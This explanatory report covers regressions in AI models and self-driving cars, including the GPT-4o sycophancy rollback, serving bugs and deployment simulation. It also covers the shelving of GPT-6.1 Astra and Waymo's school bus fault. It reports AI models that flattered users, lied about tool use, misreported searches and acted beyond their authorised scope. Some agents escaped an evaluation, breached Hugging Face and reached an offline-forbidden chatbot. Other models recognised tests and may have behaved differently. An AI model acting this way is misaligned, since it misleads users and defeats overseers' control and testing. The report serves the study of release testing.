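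Some notice periods are now longer. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) summarises the policies of three providers. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google publishes the earliest possible shutdown date for each generally available model and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

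After a provider retires a model version, outsiders can rescore its saved answers but cannot ask it new questions. A customer who finds an error in the replacement therefore cannot tell whether the old version would have made it too. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but its customers cannot run them.

Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved a program away from a retired model, and estimates that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. Half came more than 39 days after it. Many of these programs were probably not in active use, but 40% of the late changes repaired a live product. In one application that identified animal breeds, the error-handling code hid the failure and returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

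Longer notice seems to help developers move on time. They moved late in 89% of cases involving Anthropic's models, where they had 60 to 114 days' notice, but in only 13% of cases when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one of its services. That service required customers to rewrite their code, which may also have made them plan ahead.

Few developers appear to have tested the replacement. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, although 11% of the changes added some kind of check to the code. Thorough testing takes time. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio's first attempt to move its prompts to a new model took a couple of months. Tursio later reduced this to a couple of weeks by rewriting only the prompts that failed a small set of tests, running its full regression suite, and adding any new failures to the small set.

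### Whether a snapshot stays the same

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different. Changes that a provider makes without a new label are harder to detect. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to check for them. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and some APIs return the highest of these. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply, and compared the average probabilities from one day to the next. At one OpenAI model's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year.

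They monitored 189 API connections from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per connection every 14 months. None was on the 19 connections run by OpenAI. All but three affected open-weight models, which have public parameters and are hosted by many companies. The method reacts to new hardware or serving software as well as to retraining, and does not measure whether the answers got worse. Two providers replied that they could not share details.

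Reports from 2026 suggest that a snapshot can still behave differently from month to month. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o snapshot dated August 2024 to judge the output of other AI systems. It found a strong effect in eight runs in May and none in eight identical runs in June, and concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in the same snapshot in the second half of 2025, so any update came later. A change in the software that runs the model could also explain the difference.

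*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also reports that its results changed between June and August, even though the model version was fixed. One of its measures of bias halved while another stayed the same, and the model began to refuse two questions about animals' medical care. Customers can choose a model version, but they don't control the software that serves it.

Random variation can easily be mistaken for drift. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, and the next day's code failed one of them. The paper suggests an unannounced change to the model, but random variation could explain a single failure equally well. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) separates drift from random variation better by running each chatbot twice a day. For every model, the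 scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day.

General names still carry the larger risk. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one general name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. It also criticises this and other drift studies for not stating how small a change they could have detected.

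### The same pattern in newer models

The effect of the prompt has persisted too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. One of its two prompts produced far more regressions than the other in nearly every model family. With the better prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of correct judgements, but moving back lost 21.8%. Returning to an old version after a disappointing update may therefore cause more regressions than the update did.

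In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured regressions in three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by asking each model 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as improved or regressed only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance as a likely explanation.

| Update and test | Change in average accuracy (points) | Questions improved (%) | Questions regressed (%) |
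|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5, specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| 5.4 to 5.5, olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| 5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

Every update produced both improvements and regressions on every test. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' performance was neither nearly perfect nor very poor, so the shares of improvements and regressions would be lower on easier material.

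The 2023 argument about formatting also applies to the last row. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than its predecessor on instruction following under strict scoring. The decline shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu used a looser score that ignores surface differences in format.

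## 2025–2026: What release tests of language models missed and caught

A provider can run the old and new versions of a model side by side before a release, which its customers often cannot do. In April 2025 OpenAI tested and approved an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

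OpenAI began rolling out the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

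The problem came from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including ones that made better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of a user and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This fits the warning by Sculley and colleagues that changing anything changes everything, since testing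 each change on its own can't show their combined effect.

OpenAI then checked the combined update in four ways. It ran stored tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, with generally good results. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Staff who knew the intended behaviour well spent time talking to the model. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in ordinary use, and they seemed to like it.

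The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

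The A/B test was poor evidence on this point because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward signal used. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more of it, and a test based on those ratings counts the result as an improvement. A larger group of users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. A regression suite could have caught the problem if it had included conversations in which the old version politely disagreed with a user.

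OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release. Testers' impressions could be grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also promised to improve its stored tests and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so it promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. That last promise matters most to anyone who keeps an error catalogue, although OpenAI can only describe the limitations it has found.

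Testers will sometimes dislike a harmless change, and if their impressions can block a release, that change may be held back. OpenAI set no threshold for how much doubt is enough to block a release.

### A habit that spread from one personality

A reward signal also led OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff looked into the model's verbal habits because users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, not because a test score had fallen. A researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked them to include the word.

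ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, one of which was "Nerdy". It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. A reward signal meant to encourage this personality had favoured answers with creature words. OpenAI applied the signal only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Such a habit can spread further when developers use the model's own answers as examples in later training.

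OpenAI removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The company had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

Goblins are mostly harmless, but a less visible habit could spread in the same way. The increase from one release to the next may always be too small to worry about, so a developer also has to compare the new release with much older ones to notice slow growth.

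### Faults in the software that serves a model

A model's errors can change even when the model does not. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the reports to three faults in the software that runs the models, and denied that the company ever lowers quality because of demand.

The first fault began on 5 August. It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts, and those servers gave worse answers. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests.

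The second began on 25 August with a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might include a Thai or Chinese word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

A repair exposed the third fault. The serving software produces an answer by picking one token at a time, usually from among the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic had discovered that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed. But the workaround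 had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Sculley and colleagues had warned that repairs can do harm in this way.

This fault was hard to test for because it depended on how many requests the server handled together, which operations ran before and after, and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports that matched it in Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

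### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic runs standard tests and safety evaluations before it changes its software, and it tries changes on small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the three faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still answer a test question correctly. The evaluations were noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

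An error that affects few requests is hard to detect from a test score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, a model normally answers 80% of them correctly, and 0.8% of its requests go to the wrong server. Even if the model got all eight affected questions wrong, its score would fall by at most 0.8 points, while chance alone typically moves such a score by more than a point.

The effect on users was easier to notice. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Even a rare fault can affect many people when each of them sends many messages. If each message had an independent 1% chance of going to the wrong server, about 30% of people who sent 36 messages would have it happen at least once. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people received a run of bad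 answers and others none.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service. Tests before release would miss a fault in routing requests if they ran on correctly configured servers. Misrouting also affected customers who used the models through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's. An error catalogue for a language model may therefore need to record who served the model and when, as well as its version.

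### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

A similar wave of complaints came in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced it to three changes in Claude Code and related products, rather than in the model itself. The changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through the API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long delays made the program appear frozen. In the company's tests, the change had made results slightly worse but responses much faster, and Anthropic accepted the trade-off. It had misjudged how much users would mind the worse results, and it reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.

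The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting it at every later step. Claude kept working, but increasingly without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and seemed forgetful. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce. Like the fault in Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3, which began when a car left standby, the bug appeared only after a period of inactivity. Both cases suggest that developers should also test how a system resumes work after a pause.

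The third change came on 16 April, when Anthropic added a system prompt line that limited the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

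So a suitable test existed, but it wasn't in the original suite. Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises to roll out changes more gradually when they might reduce quality, and to have more of its staff use the public version.

### Tests built from past conversations

All of these suites depend on somebody deciding in advance what to test. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described an alternative that draws its test cases from what users have recently asked. They developed it further in 2026, under the name deployment simulation.

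Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The candidate model then writes the next response. An automated audit looks for new kinds of bad behaviour, and another model follows fixed instructions to mark each response for known kinds, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. The share of marked responses is the forecast for the new release. Once the release is in use, they apply the same procedure to real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

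A simple count would give a forecast of zero for any behaviour that the sample happened not to contain. To avoid this, the researchers use

forecast rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

where K is the number of marked responses and N the number of all responses. With no cases among 100,000 responses, the forecast is about 0.5 per 100,000.

As in Waymo's replay of recorded driving, the people in the recordings can't react to the new release. Williams and colleagues therefore simulate only one response per conversation. They report that in early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

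A random sample of conversations can reveal regressions because, unlike a suite of old errors, it consists mostly of cases in which the old model behaved acceptably. But the published results compare only the totals for each kind of behaviour, which can hide regressions.

### How well the forecasts held

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). It measured each error as the factor by which the forecast was too high or too low. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The table gives some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 responses.

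| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which would have been useful to know before the release. Its worst failure was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. For the last three rows, the simulation was less accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

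The simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and no better on average. OpenAI emphasises that the simulation gave the closer forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

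The simulation compares more favourably with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and so resemble a suite of old errors. Across three updates, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7, about as many as expected by chance. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

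The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence a little. Williams and colleagues registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release, but improved the simulation afterwards and registered new ones on 20 April. They had not yet looked at the results, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to them, but the published figures differ slightly from those OpenAI had when it decided to release the model. The researchers also corrected two errors after seeing the results, and both corrections made the comparison less favourable to their method.

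To find out where the forecasts went wrong, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with separate software, and say they have since corrected this.

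For the typical behaviour, rates varied more while a single release was in use than between neighbouring releases, although OpenAI was changing the system prompts during that time. A catalogue that gives one rate per release may therefore leave out quite large changes.

### What the simulation can find

The automated audit of the simulated conversations found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. The researchers ran this audit after the release, but OpenAI could have run it before. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so this one success is little evidence of how many other kinds the audit would find.

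Like road testing, the method covers too few cases to measure rare behaviour. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handled 100 million messages a day, a failure that happened once in 200,000 would occur 500 times a day. If a failure happened once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million would have about a 10% chance of including it, and the audit might still overlook it. OpenAI continues to use difficult and hostile prompts to look for rare but serious failures.

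Agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to simulate. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model might do damage if it acted on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' outputs. The imitation was convincing when this model had access to the original recording, the code as it stood at the time and examples of real outputs. Another model, asked which of two recordings was real, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of this kind for the company's internal programming work.

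### A release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, internal tests did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also gave less accurate accounts of what it had done.

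Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It had improved in that it was less likely to give up on difficult work. The two results may be connected, because persistence makes a model more useful on hard problems but more dangerous when it meets a restriction. Jain described this as a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* calls the change a regression and says that OpenAI planned to look for its cause.

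In its 2025 decision on GPT-4o, OpenAI had released a model that did well on its measurements despite doubts about its behaviour. In 2026 it held back a more capable model because of its behaviour, which is what it had promised after the rollback. The company also had stronger reasons for caution by then. Its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. On 20 September a different model had reached a public chatbot during training that was supposed to be offline. Tests before a release can't prevent that kind of incident, because it happens during training.

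How well a model stays within its authorised scope is also hard to measure with one number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two models in simulated cyberattacks and found that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its scope more often. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued after the testers told it that anything not on their list was off limits.

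Both results can be correct, because the tests differed in their tasks and settings. OpenAI's result may show that GPT-6 Astra had become reliable in situations like the known incident, and AISI's may show that this reliability did not extend to other situations. An error catalogue with a single entry for "exceeds its authority" would have recorded a repair based on OpenAI's result and a regression based on AISI's, so a catalogue also needs to describe the situation in which an error occurs.

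OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra and instead introduced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, together with a model for everyday work (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had recently resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. A new release seven weeks later doesn't prove that OpenAI found the cause of the regression, since a developer can suppress a behaviour without understanding where it came from.

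### When a model recognises a test

Any test of behaviour assumes that the model acts in the test as it would in use, but a model that recognises a test may act differently. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 read complete records of a model's work and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so it found almost no signs that the simulated conversations were not real.

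A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and if it does notice, it may not behave differently. But GPT-5.2 mentioned being under evaluation far more often in tests of its alignment than in real use. Outside testers have met the same problem with other companies' models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which the testing organisation Apollo Research examined an early version of the model. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could conclude much from the result.

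During a test, a model may behave better if it infers that it is being watched, or take more liberties if it infers that the scenario isn't real. AISI acknowledged that awareness of the simulation could have affected GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in its tests, but maintained that the model had still failed to follow instructions.

When developers compare releases, a fault can also wrongly appear fixed because the new model recognises that it is being tested. If an old release misbehaves in 10% of test cases and a new one in 5%, the new release may be better, or it may have the same faults but recognise the test in half of the cases where it would otherwise have misbehaved. In the second case, users would still encounter a fault that had been removed from the catalogue on this evidence.

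### How test sets decay

Even a test that a model does not recognise loses value over time, partly because models stop failing it. OpenAI's difficult prompts about extremism produced no failures in GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. In real use, the rates of such content for these models were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses. These are small numbers, but the prompts could not detect even the large changes between them. Such a set can still detect the return of an old error, but not failures that take a new form.

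The questions and answers in public test sets can also end up in training data, and a model can then pass from memory. OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of programming problems, are evidence that widely used tests become less reliable over time.

Conversations also become outdated as people find new uses for a model and developers give it new tools. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. Age explains only part of the difference, because the people in WildChat used a separate free service and had agreed to publication. Still, using the old conversations, the researchers identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, which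 is useful to outside researchers without access to OpenAI's data.

A developer can keep a test suite current by regularly adding recent conversations and removing old ones, but then successive releases are no longer scored on the same test. To tell whether an error on a new item is a regression, the developer has to run the old release on that item too.

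## August 2025 to November 2026: Waymo's school bus regression and its repair

In October 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were passing stopped school buses more often than before. Its engineers compared releases and traced the increase to one from August. The company later published the cause.

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road without a median, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). State laws vary for wider or divided roads.

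### How two working parts produced an error

Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars already had a feature that kept them from impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software classified the car as impeding one, it could move the car on.

The release of 20 August 2025 changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. It then ranked clearing the way above staying stopped, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's report gives no example, but the software may have predicted that the bus would soon pull away, so that a car stopped close to it seemed to be in its path.

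According to Waymo, neither part had caused this behaviour before the August release. The fault came from the connection between them, much like the entanglement Sculley and colleagues described.

Waymo had deployed the release broadly by mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted, which Waymo later identified as the first known case. In October its engineers found the cause and wrote a correction, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board, which had also considered how often human drivers pass school buses, decided to file a recall. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the hotfix. Waymo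 knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last installation. A rollback might have been quicker, but it would have brought back any errors that the August release had fixed. The hotfix instead changed the ranking to put staying still for a school bus above making way for priority vehicles. Such a repair also needs a test that the cars still make way everywhere else.

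### What test could have caught it

Separate tests of the priority feature and the predictions could easily have missed the fault. A test of the priority feature would check whether a car clears the way for a bus. A test of the predictions would compare them with what other road users did, and a new prediction method could score better on average while being wrong about a few stopped buses.

The cars slowed or stopped correctly at first, so they would have passed a simulation that ended at that point, or one that checked only for collisions. To catch the error, a test of the whole software would have to keep the school bus stopped for as long as a real one stops, and fail any car that drives past before the bus folds in its arm. Waymo has not said whether it ran such a test on the August release.

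Replaying recorded drives works unusually well in this case, because a stopped school bus doesn't need to react to the new software. Schools were closed for much of the summer, but recordings from the spring would have been enough.

Revealing the fault would probably have taken a manageable number of recordings. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars met school buses thousands of times a week. If that means 3,000, and the rate was the same the previous autumn, the cars had 27,000 encounters in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November. Waymo's report lists 13 known cases of the fault (the 12 citations and the case of 22 September), or about one in 2,100 encounters. By the same reasoning as for test mileage, replaying about 6,200 encounters would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one case. The fleet would record that many in about two weeks.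 If other cases went unnoticed, fewer recordings would have been enough.

A cautious rollout would have been less likely to reveal the regression. At the fleet's usual mileage, the 13 cases correspond to one per 1.4 million miles. At that rate, a first stage of 100 cars would have had only about a 25% chance of a case in four weeks.

It is harder to know before the release that school buses need this much testing. Engineers can trace which functions use the part they have changed, but nearly every driving decision depends on what other road users are expected to do. If 50 functions can conflict with one another, engineers have 1,225 pairs to test. They could shorten the list by starting with situations in which the law requires a car to stay still, such as at a stopped school bus, a red light or a police officer's signal, and checking that no other goal can override the rule.

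### Incidents after the repair

Most of the public evidence about the repair comes from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. On 20 November 2025, the school district told Waymo in a letter that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the school year began, an average of 1.5 times a week (Austin ISD, 2025). In one case, the car passed while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

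Five of the 19 cases came after Waymo's 5 November letter to the district about software updates, and the district concluded that the updates weren't working. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, three days before the hotfix had reached every car, so the cars in these five cases may not have had it yet.

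Later cases are better evidence. Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school, and Waymo had refused. On 19 December, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. Two more cases followed on 12 and 14 January, and by 23 January the district had documented 23 in all.

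Well before then, when it announced the recall on 5 December, Waymo had said it believed the fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Peña claimed that the cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

Human drivers also often pass stopped school buses illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports the district transport director's count of a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles in Austin. Over a school year of about 36 weeks, that is more than 190 a week, and Waymo's 1.5 a week is less than 1% of that. But Waymo's cars were also a small share of the traffic, so a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that each group met, which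 Waymo has for its own cars but has not published.

### A wrong answer from a person

The hotfix could not have removed the cause of the 12 January case. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and recommends improvements, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

An empty Waymo car was travelling towards a school bus that had stopped to pick up students. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the cars from a distance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the bus had extended both stop arms. The Waymo car, which had waited while four other vehicles passed the bus, then drove on, and the vehicle behind it followed.

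NTSB's account is preliminary and the agency has not determined the probable cause. On these facts, though, the car had waited correctly until a person told it that it didn't have to. The question itself suggests that the software was not certain whether the signals were active. Recognising them may have been a wider problem, since Waymo met the district in December to review data on different light patterns, as Lung and Carlson report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

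An error catalogue therefore needs to record more than the release number. The remote agents are part of how the system drives, and their training, their instructions and the wording of the questions they receive can change while the software stays the same. A test of the software alone would also miss this error unless it included wrong answers from the agent.

### NHTSA's query into the recall

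On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query checks whether a recall worked, and NHTSA had earlier opened one on Tesla's Autopilot. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) describes the agency's filing, in which NHTSA states that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. NHTSA kept the total confidential. The filing lists only eight citations from Austin, and it is unclear why the district counted so many more.

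NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

A majority of the incidents came after the repair, but that period was also much longer. There were about nine weeks between the broad deployment of the August release and the end of the repair, nearly all of them school weeks, and about 36 school weeks between the end of the repair and the opening of the query. If the cars had passed buses equally often in every school week, 80% of the incidents would have come after the repair. If the repair had cut the weekly number by three quarters, the incidents would have split evenly between the two periods. A majority is therefore consistent with a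 repair that did nothing and with one that cut the weekly number by almost three quarters. If any of the incidents happened before mid-September, fewer would belong to the nine weeks and the improvement would be smaller.

The fleet also grew. The 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and a recall the following summer covered 3,871. By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). If the cars met more buses each week, the same number of incidents would mean a lower rate per bus.

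Reporting also changed, which probably raised the later count. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any of the passes. The district found them only when it reviewed its camera footage after a widely reported case in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. After that, the district, the press and two federal agencies were looking for more.

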